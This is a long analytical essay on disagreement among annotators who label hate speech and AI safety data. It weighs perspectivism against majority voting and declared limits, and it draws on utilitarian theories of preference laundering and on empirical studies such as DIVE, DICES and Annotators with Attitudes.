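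Cercas Curry and colleagues need the stereotype test because they want to count prejudices that are still widely accepted, including flattering ones. But the culture then supplies only the stereotypes, not the judgment that they are harmful. The researchers support that judgment by pointing to what stereotypes do to people, such as limiting their personal and professional development. This makes their position stronger than an appeal to local custom. It also means that the case for overruling a racist annotator depends on a moral judgment about harm, and a developer should be prepared to defend it as a moral judgment.

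The researchers who write the definitions have their own values. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages, using the sociologist Max Weber's concept of an ideal type, a simplified picture of something complicated that emphasizes what its maker thinks important and plays down the rest. Someone who thinks of hate speech mainly as slurs, for instance, will overlook antisemitic conspiracy theories that refer to global control in coded language. Of the 135 datasets, 41 used a definition written by their creators, 71 used a borrowed one, and 23 had no reported definition.

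Written rules also change, so the same post can break a platform's rule one year and comply with it the next. Wang, Caines and Hutchings give the example of Meta and X, which have both altered their policies on transphobic hate speech. They advise researchers to document their values and assumptions, and regard each dataset's conception of hate as valid in its own context. Documentation would let a developer see whose norm a dataset applies, but if two well-documented datasets give the same post opposite labels, the developer still has to choose between them.

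### Unclear borders

Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms are unclear in borderline cases. The book chapter *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* opens with a list of such cases, including calling someone "fatty", using a homophobic slur against a straight person, and saying that trans women are not women. People in the same country appeal to opposing norms about the last of these, so an annotator can't settle it by consulting her society's norm.

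For borderline cases, Cercas Curry and colleagues call for continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. They draw on Douglas, who argued that a community strengthens itself by working out together what counts as dirt. Unclear cases don't put clear ones in doubt, but developers most need labels for the unclear ones. If people are still negotiating a norm, annotators' disagreement is evidence of where the negotiation stands. So even someone who rejects the perspectivist case for keeping every annotator's label on open racism has reason to accept it for borderline cases.

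Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* They say there is no universally agreed notion of hate speech, but they don't treat every post as open to several views. Some posts are ambiguous because information is missing. Others are "polyphonic", meaning that the post is clear but several views of it are valid. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because people can reasonably disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. A post that calls for excluding a group from society and refers to the group by a slur is "monophonic", meaning that it has one valid label.

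The monophonic category does not settle how to treat an annotator who wants a minority excluded, because Khurana and colleagues describe it in two ways. They call posts monophonic when annotators are unanimous and also when only one belief is valid. These descriptions conflict when even one annotator approves of the exclusion. If unanimity is the test, his label makes the post polyphonic, and a system that represents all perspectives should represent his. His label changes nothing if validity is the test, but then someone must decide which views are valid before counting the labels.

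### Finding annotators who can tell

Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators who can recognise every instance of hate, or even to know which characteristics those annotators would need. Belonging to the targeted group isn't necessarily enough. A post may therefore have a correct label that no available annotator can reliably give.

A team in this position can't easily check its annotators, because it would already need to know the right labels. It could test them on obvious cases, but an annotator who recognises an open slur may still miss a coded one. Letting annotators decline items helps only when they realise they are missing something. Someone who has never come across a coded insult sees an ordinary phrase and has no reason to decline.

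Wang, Caines and Hutchings found that 78 of the 135 datasets they examined gave no information on annotator demographics, and that only seven reported annotators' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. For most of the others, nobody can now find out whether a dissenting annotator knew something the majority didn't.

The concession gives perspectivists some unexpected support. A team that can't tell in advance which annotators are competent loses evidence when it reduces their labels to one. It would do better to keep each label, along with any relevant experience the annotator is willing to disclose, and revise the verdict if a dissenter turns out to have understood the post best. The team can keep the labels because one of them may be right, without assuming that they all are.

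### How far apart the two camps are

Perspectivists still use the language of equal validity. The 2026 call for papers from NLPerspectives, the main perspectivist workshop, lists abuse detection among the tasks in which several points of view "may be equally valid". *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of personalised content moderation, treats each hate speech label as a valid expression of an individual's perspective rather than an error against an objective standard. Both rely on the assumption that Cercas Curry and colleagues dispute.

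However, the critics and the perspectivists overlap a good deal. Abercrombie, who wrote *Subjective Isms?* with two others, is also an editor of the *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025) with Basile, a leading perspectivist. Both also worked on the survey by Frenda and colleagues. The NLPerspectives programme for 2026 lists a paper by Abercrombie on what truth means in the field. Valette published his criticism in the proceedings of the same workshop.

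Cercas Curry and Abercrombie had also built a dataset of abuse in conversations with chatbots, with Rieser in 2021. Röttger and colleagues say that its guidelines left expert annotators considerable room for subjectivity and that the team didn't try to resolve disagreements. *Subjective Isms?* still allows that researchers may gain much from examining individual annotators' responses. It objects when a developer counts a racist annotator's "safe" label as one of several correct answers to whether a post is racist, but not when a perspectivist keeps the label as a record of what that annotator thinks.

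## The case for keeping disagreement within declared limits

A team can value disagreement among annotators and still rule out some answers. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that perspectivists already work within such limits but seldom state them. These critics are sympathetic to perspectivism and want datasets to reflect a wide range of views. One of them, Talat, also co-wrote *Subjective Isms?*.

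### Limits that nobody has stated

Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird. An annotator may reasonably label it "bird" or "painting", but not "cat", and nobody objects if the team discards "cat". The limits of acceptable disagreement separate the differing labels a team treats as views worth keeping from those it doesn't. For hate speech, people disagree about where those limits lie, and researchers often leave them unstated, even for terms as central as "toxicity".

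*Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes hate speech and sexism detection as tasks that expose models to a "multiplicity of plausible human perspectives". The word "plausible" implies that some perspectives don't qualify, but a reader can't tell whether approval of a hateful post is excluded. Aroyo and Welty's phrase "reasonable interpretations" is unclear in the same way.

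People can't argue with an unstated limit. If a team announces that it will discard labels approving of violence against certain groups, a critic can reply that the list of groups is too short, or that the rule will catch satire. The critic has no rule to object to if the limit depends only on how the annotators happened to vote. Fleisig and colleagues warn that unstated limits may be hard to change even when they are demonstrably unfair.

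One recommendation is that teams state any limits on acceptable disagreement before labelling begins, then publish those limits afterwards with the reasons for discarding any data. A team that has already seen the labels can set limits that exclude the answers it dislikes. The recommendation doesn't settle who should have the authority to set the limits.

Annotators also need to know what their labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to say an outfit broke the code than to say it had the features the code prohibited. They seem to have been thinking about what would happen to the person wearing it.

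An annotator who thinks "unsafe" will get a post's author punished may choose "safe" out of leniency, and her label will look just like one from someone who agrees with the post. A team could avoid some of these labels by telling annotators what the system will do with their answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend this, along with an "unsure" option and space for comments.

### From democratic to expert-driven labelling

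Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". At the democratic end, every annotator's label has equal weight, as in a majority vote. At the expert-driven end, a team asks only people with expertise in the question, such as doctors for a medical task or speakers of a language for a translation. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as expertise, so a panel of people who have been harassed could fall near the expert-driven end.

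They don't say that one point on the range suits every task. They write that asking people without medical training to label scans would be unreasonable, but that all members' views matter when a community sets its norms. Teams should choose deliberately instead of voting by default, and recruit accordingly. A team that wants to reflect a population needs a representative sample of it, while one that wants expertise should match annotators to items they know about. A team can also recruit extra people from groups that would otherwise be too small to affect the result.

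Safety labelling is hard to place on the range between democratic and expert-driven labelling. It concerns a community's norms, which is a reason to ask everyone, but some members know much more than others about particular harms. Neither approach settles what to do about an annotator who wants an ethnic minority gone. He belongs to the community, so a democratic procedure counts his vote. An expert-driven procedure might exclude him for knowing too little, but he may know a great deal about racist language because he uses it. After choosing whom to ask, a team still has to decide whether to accept any answer those people give.

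### When suppressing disagreement does damage

Philosophers writing about AI development call it perspectival homogenization when a development team suppresses disagreement without a good reason. They regard it as both an ethical and an epistemic risk, because it can wrong people and leave the team knowing less. For example, when an annotator understands a dialect that the rest of her panel misreads and the others outvote her, the team treats her word as worth less than theirs and also mislabels a friendly remark.

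Under this idea, only unjustified suppression of disagreement is a problem, so a team doesn't have to keep every label. The team has to ask what a particular disagreement contributes. A disagreement has epistemic value if the dissenter has evidence the others lack or makes them check a shared assumption. It has ethical value if it gets a hearing for people whose views others tend to discount.

When an annotator marks a call to drive out a minority as safe because he agrees with it, his label has little value, either as evidence about harm or as a remedy for unfair dismissal. He understood the post the same way the other annotators did, so he tells the team nothing new about whether it threatens anyone, though a researcher studying prejudice may still want his label. The others also haven't discounted his view because of who he is. He may belong to a group that people tend to ignore, which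 is a reason to listen to him about things his position has taught him, but whether this post is safe isn't among those things.

The team still needs a reason for excluding his label. Being in the minority isn't enough, because the woman who understood the dialect was in the minority too.

### What a majority vote removes

A team needs a declared limit even if it decides labels by majority vote. The vote often removes extreme views, but only because few annotators hold them.

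Suppose that 20% of a team's potential annotators would mark an explicit threat against a minority as safe, and the rest would mark it as unsafe. On randomly chosen panels of five, the hostile annotators would win the vote about 6% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of the same potential annotators belong to that minority, and that only they recognise a certain coded insult. They would win the vote on it less than 1% of the time. Majority voting would overrule the people who understand the insult more often than the people who approve of the threat, only because there are fewer of them.

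If 60% of the available annotators were hostile, panels of five deciding by majority vote would label the threat safe about 68% of the time. Larger panels would make this worse, and panels of 101 would label it safe about 98% of the time. When most annotators share a prejudice, a majority vote therefore makes it the official answer instead of filtering it out.

These percentages are invented, but real groups of annotators are often lopsided. Fleisig and colleagues report that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and they cite work by Prabhakaran and colleagues showing that aggregated labels disproportionately match those of white annotators. Teams also often let annotators label as many items as they like, so the most prolific can dominate a dataset. Capping each person's labels would help with that, but small groups could still be outvoted.

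Fleisig and colleagues think that two meanings of "bias" make the problem harder to see. In statistics, an annotator is biased if her answers differ systematically from the true value, while in ordinary speech she is biased if she is prejudiced. If a team treats the average label as the truth, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and the team can easily assume she is prejudiced too. But she may know more about the item than the others do, in which case the average reflects prejudice. Practitioners in an earlier study by Kapania and colleagues could not tell minority opinions from noise.

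Majority voting can also set the boundary of hate speech without anyone having discussed it. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo examined HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive", whereas an even spread across the three pairs of labels would put about a third there. They conclude that the annotators had different values about where hate begins. The percentage alone can't establish this, since annotators may also have misread posts or found the two labels hard to tell apart. But if they are right, the boundary in the finished dataset depends on which annotators happened to see each post.

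### Three ways to draw the limit

If a team shouldn't exclude labels for being rare, it needs some other test. It could look at content, and exclude a label that approves of harm to others. It could look at cause, and exclude a label that results from inattention, misreading or prejudice. Or it could look at standing, and exclude a label from someone who would bear none of the harm. The tests give different results for annotators who all choose "safe":

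| Who chose "safe", and why | Content | Cause | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who wants a minority gone, about a call to expel it | Drop | Drop only if prejudice counts as a bad cause | Drop |
| An outsider who pressed the wrong button on that post | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| An outsider who detests the post but thinks websites may carry it | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| A member of the minority who has grown used to such posts | Keep | Keep | Keep |
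| A speaker of the dialect, about a friendly remark in it | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Utilitarians faced a similar choice long before safety filters existed. They hold that a society should maximize its members' total satisfaction, and many measure satisfaction by how far people get what they want. Taken literally, this means a sadist's wish to hurt someone counts in favour of letting him do it.

The comparison fits best when a team treats safety labels as votes on what a system should do, because it is then adding up people's preferences. It fits less well when the team treats them as judgments about whether a post threatens anyone, because the team may discard a judgment for being false without commenting on the annotator's motives.

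### Excluding approval of harm

The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, wanted to exclude malicious preferences by their content. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he removes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the total that a society should maximise. He bases people's moral duties to one another on general goodwill, and argues that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The malicious man remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

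Harsanyi's limit, unlike a vote, doesn't depend on how many people hold a preference. *Laundering preferences*, by the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010), quotes him as saying that sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a very large number of them would enjoy it very much. The limit applies to particular preferences rather than whole people, so a team that followed it would discard a hostile annotator's approval of a threat but keep that annotator's labels on medical advice or fireworks.

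Goodin explains why blocking the bad result may not be enough. A society can count everyone's preferences and then use rights to rule out certain outcomes, which he calls filtering outputs. Or it can refuse to count some preferences at all, which he calls filtering inputs. He prefers to filter inputs because a society that weighs a wish to degrade someone has already disrespected that person, whatever it decides.

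A developer faces the same choice. It can train a filter on every label and add a fixed rule that blocks calls to expel a minority, or it can leave labels that approve of such calls out of the training. The fixed rule may protect users just as well on the posts it covers, but a member of that minority could still object that the developer had weighed her safety against someone's wish to be rid of her. Goodin's argument allows the developer to keep the excluded labels on record, because he wants official decisions to ignore such preferences but accepts that people may still hold and voice them.

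The main difficulty with the content test is that an annotator who chooses "safe" hasn't said he approves of harm. The team can infer approval only if it already knows the post is harmful, which is what it hired annotators to determine. Even then it may infer wrongly, because people can call a tweet hateful without wanting it banned, as Ross and colleagues' participants often did. If "unsafe" means a website should remove the tweet, such people will mark hateful tweets "safe" while condemning them. Harsanyi's rule raises a related problem. In a note, he compares it with the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's principle that people are obliged to respect only one another's legitimate interests, and observes that Nelson offered no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward,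 but he leaves it for another occasion.

The strongest defence of declared limits is that they needn't cover every item. Fleisig and colleagues mention checking annotators' work with control items on which researchers are willing to assume no reasonable disagreement could occur. A team could use similar items to set a limit, declaring before labelling that a post openly calling for a group's expulsion is harmful and that it won't train a model on "safe" labels for such posts. This isn't circular, because the team defends its verdict without relying on the labels it will exclude. On unclear cases, such as a chatbot's cheerful remark about fireworks, it would keep the disagreement. It could also ask annotators separately whether a post is harmful and whether a system may show it, to distinguish people who would tolerate hateful speech from people who agree with it.

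The reply works only for items that really are clear. If a team stretches its list of clear cases to include whatever its staff find distasteful, it will exclude views it should have considered. Others could at least see the list and criticise it.

### Excluding labels by their cause

Harsanyi also offers a way to discount preferences without calling them immoral. He distinguishes people's manifest preferences, which show in what they do, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were calm enough to choose well. In his later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he imagines a patient named Ron who has pneumonia and asks for an ineffective drug because he thinks it is the best one. Someone who gives him the effective drug instead is serving Ron's own informed preference.

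Many bad safety labels come from missing information. An annotator who marks a coded insult "safe" because she has never come across it would presumably change her answer if someone explained it, so correcting her label doesn't overrule her values. Explaining the insult and asking her again would be better still, since she may say that she understood it all along and still considers it harmless.

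This test is attractive because it judges people by their own standards, but it doesn't exclude the view of an annotator who fully understands a hateful post and likes it. Harsanyi acknowledged that some antisocial preferences "may very well be" a person's true ones, which is why he needed a separate rule against malice.

Goodin tries to go further while still relying on people's own preferences. He argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the person's greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public respect for the dignity he attacks, and policy can respect that dignity on his behalf. This argument wouldn't work on a man who wants a minority to leave the country, because their departure would satisfy him whether or not anyone respected them.

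Goodin also suggests that people might agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. He concedes that a majority may be quite sure it will never need such restraint from some small minorities, and that a society may eventually have to exclude preferences based on ideals that the people concerned don't share.

A team could add prejudice to its list of bad causes. That would rule out the hostile annotator's labels, but the team would have to explain why prejudice disqualifies a label when other strong convictions don't. The natural answer is that prejudice leads people to accept harm to others, but giving that answer means relying on the content test again. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* sorts disagreement by cause but doesn't list prejudice as a bad cause. It separates disagreement that better design would resolve from disagreement that reflects people's social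 position, including their race and party, and recommends strong perspectivism for the latter. Under that classification, a prejudice common among supporters of one party could count as a genuine difference in values, and a team would model it like any other.

An annotator can also choose the correct label for a bad reason. Someone who hates a politician may mark his threat against a journalist "unsafe" out of spite and still be correct. A team that discarded her label because of her motive would lose a correct answer.

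Supporters of the cause test can answer these objections by narrowing it to carelessness and misunderstanding. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) defines reliability as an annotator's consistency, whatever her stance. Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether people agree with themselves when they see the same item twice, instead of removing those who disagree with others, and using several rounds of qualifying tasks to keep out spam. These checks would protect the lone annotator who understands a dialect, since she gives the same answer each time, but they would also let through a consistent bigot. That is acceptable if the team uses the test only to find out whether annotators mean what they say, and has another test for deciding what to do with sincere labels. Even the narrow test requires the team to detect what caused a label, which is often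 hard.

### Excluding people who bear none of the harm

Sen and Williams, who edited the collection that includes Harsanyi's essay, suggest that a preference's importance may depend on whose life it concerns. In their introduction, they imagine that Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but feels even more strongly that Ms B shouldn't read it. A utilitarian who measures importance by strength of desire gives more weight to his wish about her reading. Sen and Williams reply that his wish about his own reading may matter more, because he arguably has a right to decide that, while her reading is outside his sphere.

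Critics of utilitarianism complain that it treats people as mere places where satisfaction happens, and so overlooks who is doing what to whom. One could say the same of a team that counts "safe" labels on a threat without asking whom it threatens. When an annotator outside the targeted group calls the threat safe, he accepts a risk on other people's behalf. A person's authority to shrug off an insult covers only insults to herself.

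If a team applied this test to every label, though, it would lose many of the labels it needs. Outsiders often notice harm, as trust and safety experts did when they objected to the "scrawny" conversation that most crowd workers had called safe. A test based only on standing also can't separate concern for other people from malice, because both are preferences about other people's lives. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) covers both altruistic and antisocial preferences in its discussion of which preferences to launder.

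It is also hard to say who bears a harm. Goodin discusses the old objection that every action affects somebody besides the person who does it. Counting only effects on people's rights would avoid this, but then the idea of being affected can't be used to work out what rights people have. A man who wants a minority gone will say that their presence affects him. Some material, such as instructions for a weapon, puts everyone at risk, so asking who is affected excludes nobody. If a team uses demographic details to guess who bears a harm, it may choose the wrong ones. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which race was important for predicting disagreement but gender and education weren't.

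The people who bear a harm may also underrate it. Sen and Williams point out that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom, or may have been brought up not to want it. Similarly, a woman who has heard the same insult all her life may label it safe because she no longer expects anything better. Her label reflects how she copes, but it is weak evidence that the insult is harmless.

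These objections are serious if an annotator's standing decides whether a label is kept. They matter less if standing only affects the label's weight and the team considers who would be harmed by a mistake. Wrongly passing a threat harms the people it targets, while wrongly blocking a friendly remark harms the people who talk that way, because the filter will keep treating their ordinary speech as abuse. So the dialect speaker has standing to call the remark safe, but the hostile annotator has none to call the threat safe, even though both chose the same label against the same majority. An outsider who labels a message harmful isn't waiving anyone else's protection, so the team can consider his label too, provided that people who would suffer from needless blocking can respond.

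Used this way, standing is most helpful when a team can't declare a limit beforehand because the right verdict is unclear. It gives the team a reason to consider some annotators' views more carefully without assuming they are right.

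## What dissenting safety labels express, and whether the reasons can be told apart

Whichever limit a team declares, it needs some idea of why an annotator called an item safe before deciding what to do with the label. The objection to preserving every view assumes that some annotators who choose "safe" endorse the harm. How much this matters depends on how many such labels there are and whether a team could recognise them. Researchers know a good deal about which annotators dissent but much less about why.

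### How often annotators dissent, and in which direction

Rastogi and colleagues took their images from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Five professional annotators with training in safety policy had already judged each image. According to the published counts for 5,219 images, the five disagreed on 1,143 of them, or 22%. A minority called the image unsafe in 666 of those cases, and a minority did not in the other 477. Minority safe labels are therefore common even among professionals who apply a written policy, and most of them probably didn't come from annotators who liked the pictures.

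To label the 1,000 images in its DIVE dataset, the team recruited new annotators in the United States and Britain, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. In the team's simulations, South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that everyone else passed, or 5% or 6% of all the bias images. White annotators would have passed 17 that the others flagged. An image counted only if the group and everyone else disagreed about it in at least half of 100 random draws, so a few odd answers could not produce the result. But each draw averaged five people from the same group. That average would hide a lone annotator who approved of a hateful picture, so the simulations can't show how many such annotators there were.

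Group membership has only a small effect on how two individuals' scores compare. A Black annotator's score is higher than a White annotator's with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This drops to 0.53 when annotators rate how harmful other people would find the image, and the figure for women and men drops from 0.55 to 0.52. People seem to differ more in how harmful they find an image themselves than in how harmful they expect others to find it.

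DIVE followed DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023 and which includes the "lynching tree" conversation. Besides the 350 conversations discussed earlier, DICES has a larger set of 990 chatbot conversations, judged by 119 annotators in the United States and India. Each conversation in this set received about 52 judgments. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed DIVE, DICES and six other datasets. These were the only safety datasets they found that recorded where annotators came from as well as their age and gender.

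They grouped countries by two measures from the World Values Survey, an international poll. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, knowing an annotator's cultural zone improved predictions of her ratings even after they accounted for the available demographic details. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, perhaps because all its annotators lived in two countries. The improvement in the six datasets was modest, with culture accounting for an average of about 5% of the differences between annotators that remained after demographics.

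Saakyan and colleagues also used the two measures to divide annotators into four quadrants, then looked for items that annotators in only one quadrant would probably call unsafe. They found that such items made up about 10% of most of the datasets, and concluded that a team with no annotators from the relevant quadrant would wrongly pass them as safe.

The 10% figure is rough because the test is easy to meet. A result need only be more likely than not, and a quadrant can have as few as three annotators. If each annotator in two groups of three were equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe", chance alone would produce a qualifying split on about 22% of items. Larger groups reduce these chance splits when opinion clearly leans one way, but not when an item divides people evenly. With a stricter threshold, the researchers' own figure falls to about 3%.

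Whether dissenters are calling something safe or unsafe also depends on how one describes the disagreement. DICES has only two quadrants, one for each country. The Indian annotators alone found 107 conversations unsafe, and the American annotators alone found 23. One could equally say that the Americans alone found those 107 safe. When a dataset has more than two quadrants, the method counts items that only one quadrant calls unsafe and ignores items that only one quadrant calls safe. It can therefore find harms that a narrow panel would miss, but it wasn't built to find people who excuse harms that everyone else sees.

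Two of the posts it picked out show why the reasons matter. One scolds the Roman Catholic Church for taking decades to wise up. All five annotators from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant called it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. The other post sends Uganda best wishes for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of fifteen annotators from the secular, self-expressive quadrant called that harmful, but only one of five from the secular, survival-minded quadrant did. Both posts count as the same kind of cultural blind spot. The labels can't confirm what a reader may well guess about the reasons: that the five who objected to criticism of a church were protecting an institution, and that the four survival-minded annotators who passed the Uganda post either agreed with it or didn't see what it was about.

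### What annotators' traits predict

Asking annotators about themselves can help explain their labels. For *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 5,692 risky prompts at eleven levels of harm, then selected 150 of the rewrites, mostly from the middle of the range. The 100 people who rated them also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

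Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators rated prompts as more harmful when they involved immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm or crime. Annotators' own traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Heavier social media users and people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation didn't predict ratings on their own.

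These figures don't mean that people nearly agree about harm, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to harmful. The prompt was therefore bound to explain more of the differences in ratings than the annotator. Models given examples of a person's ratings also predicted that person's other ratings better than models given only averages, which suggests that people differ in stable ways that the survey questions largely didn't capture.

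The more serious limitation for the objection about endorsement is that general traits can't capture an attitude towards a particular group. Someone may be empathetic, well educated and careful about children's safety, and still despise refugees. *PluriHarms* had only 150 prompts covering many kinds of harm, so it could provide little evidence about such a person.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compares groups of annotators with the groups that posts attack, and finds that a group's sensitivity to hate depends on the target. Transgender women were especially quick to recognise hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Atheists and young adults underestimated hate against people with impaired hearing or sight, and nonbinary annotators underestimated hate against straight people. Calling a rating an underestimate requires a standard for how hateful the post was,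 and the annotators' ratings are often meant to supply that standard. Still, the pattern gives teams reason to doubt that a group that was right about one kind of abuse will be right about others.

### Approval and tolerance

Annotators may call an item safe when the majority calls it harmful because they approve of it, or because they dislike it but think people should be free to say it. They may also know something about the wording that the majority doesn't, have misread the item, or have clicked without paying attention. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these explanations, but they seldom find one without signs of another.

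The best evidence about approval comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They recruited 641 Americans through Mechanical Turk and showed them the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing but no prejudice. One of the prejudiced posts read, "Where is white history month?" Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their beliefs.

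The researchers measured racist beliefs with questions from an established scale about whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities. Another scale measured how strongly participants believed that even hateful speech should be unrestricted. The table shows how several traits correlate with participants' average ratings of the anti-Black posts. A correlation of –1 would mean that ratings fall at a constant rate as the trait rises.

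| Annotator's trait | Rating of how racist the posts are | Rating of how offensive they are |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | –0.57 | –0.51 |
| Support for unrestricted speech | –0.47 | –0.39 |
| Conservative politics | –0.44 | –0.37 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | 0.38 |

A correlation of –0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in participants' ratings of how racist these posts were. This figure isn't comparable with the 2.3% in *PluriHarms*, because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts and measured a belief about the group those posts attacked. Their result does show how much a general survey can miss.

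In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. This design is closer to how teams usually collect labels. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive, though the effects were smaller. The link with support for unrestricted speech was weaker still and fell just short of statistical significance.

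Neither study shows that anyone labelled a post safe because they approved of it. A person who denies that racial inequality exists may sincerely fail to see what is wrong with a question about white history month. Most participants also recognised the prejudice to some degree. White participants gave the anti-Black posts in the first study an average offensiveness rating of 3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.85 among Black participants. Sap and colleagues found that certain beliefs make people more lenient towards a particular kind of abuse, as one would expect if some of them approved of it.

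People can tolerate speech they don't approve of, as Ross and colleagues' participants showed when they called tweets hateful but didn't want them banned. However, an annotator's appeal to free speech isn't good evidence that he is merely tolerant. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes research by Roussos and Dovidio on hate speech aimed at Black people. Participants who were more prejudiced against Black people were more likely to say that freedom of speech protected it, and less likely to see it as a hate crime. Some of them may have cited free speech to excuse speech they already approved of.

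Sap and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Supporters of unrestricted speech rated anti-Black posts as less racist, even though someone can call a post very racist and still defend the right to publish it. In the second study, they also rated posts in African American English as more racist. Support for free speech doesn't explain why someone would find racism in a dialect. At least among these annotators, the scale seems to have measured something besides tolerance.

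None of these studies measures what share of safety labels reflect endorsement of the harm, and there is no known published estimate. Claims that such labels are too rare to matter, or common enough to spoil a dataset, are therefore guesses. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that prejudice shifts labels in the direction the objection predicts, at least on posts about Black Americans.

### Inside knowledge, misreading and carelessness

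The standard defence of a minority "safe" label is that members of a group understand language that outsiders find offensive. Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no such difference in either study. Röttger and colleagues cite conflicting findings, in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

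Annotators' beliefs mattered more than their race here. In the second study, conservatives and people with more traditional values rated the dialect posts as more offensive. Conservatives also gave much higher racism ratings to posts containing a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly word.

These results don't rule out inside knowledge, because the researchers recorded annotators' race but not whether they spoke the dialect. Black Americans differ in how they regard the dialect, and many people who aren't Black now use it online. Only about 35 of the 173 annotators in the second study were Black, so the study might also have missed a modest difference. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect, or who understand that its distinctive words aren't inherently toxic. That would be a better test of knowledge than race, because some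 Black annotators may not be able to vouch for a post in dialect.

The same studies complicate any plan to deal with hostile annotators by watching for undue leniency. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist and harmless dialect posts as slightly more racist, though the second correlation was only 0.09. The same prejudice can therefore lead one annotator to disagree with the majority both by labeling an insult to Black people safe and by labeling a Black person's joke unsafe. Removing only that annotator's safe labels would leave the prejudiced unsafe labels in the data.

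Misreading may explain some dissenting labels, but it is hard to measure. The DIVE form let annotators answer "unsure" and say whether the picture was unclear or they lacked the cultural background to judge it. These answers identify only annotators who know they are missing something.

People also seem to miss stereotypes without realising it. Rastogi and colleagues compared the most common score DIVE's annotators gave each image with the trained annotators' majority label. The trained annotators missed many more of the images concerning bias than of the violent or sexually explicit ones. Two automatic safety filters also did badly on bias. A viewer has to know a stereotype to recognise it, whereas blood and nudity are plain to see. But the team had no demographic details for the trained annotators, so it couldn't tell whether they lacked the background or were following a policy that permitted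 the images.

There is a little more evidence about plain error. Xu, Santosh and Plank also separate error from real disagreement in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues on two datasets in which people chose between a chatbot's answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They judged which answer was better, not whether it was safe, so the proportion may differ for harm. If it is similar, correcting every mistake would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

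### Test items, repeated items and written reasons

The usual way to catch careless annotators is to plant items with an obvious answer. DIVE's annotators each judged about 50 images plus five such controls, all harmless. For one control, the prompt asked for a photograph of an Irish dog and the image showed one. An annotator who rated it harmful was presumably not paying attention, but one who chose "not at all harmful" for every image without looking would have got all five controls right.

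Rastogi and colleagues saw this problem and added a second check, which flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. But the trained annotators' majority called only 24% of the DIVE images unsafe, so someone who always agreed with them would have chosen "not harmful" for about 38 of 50 images and been flagged. The team therefore read flagged annotators' answers by hand before discarding anyone, and looked at how long each person spent on an image, whether the answers formed a pattern, and whether any comments were substantive. This should separate an idle annotator from a lenient one fairly well, but it wouldn't separate a lenient annotator from one who approved of what he saw, which wasn't its purpose.

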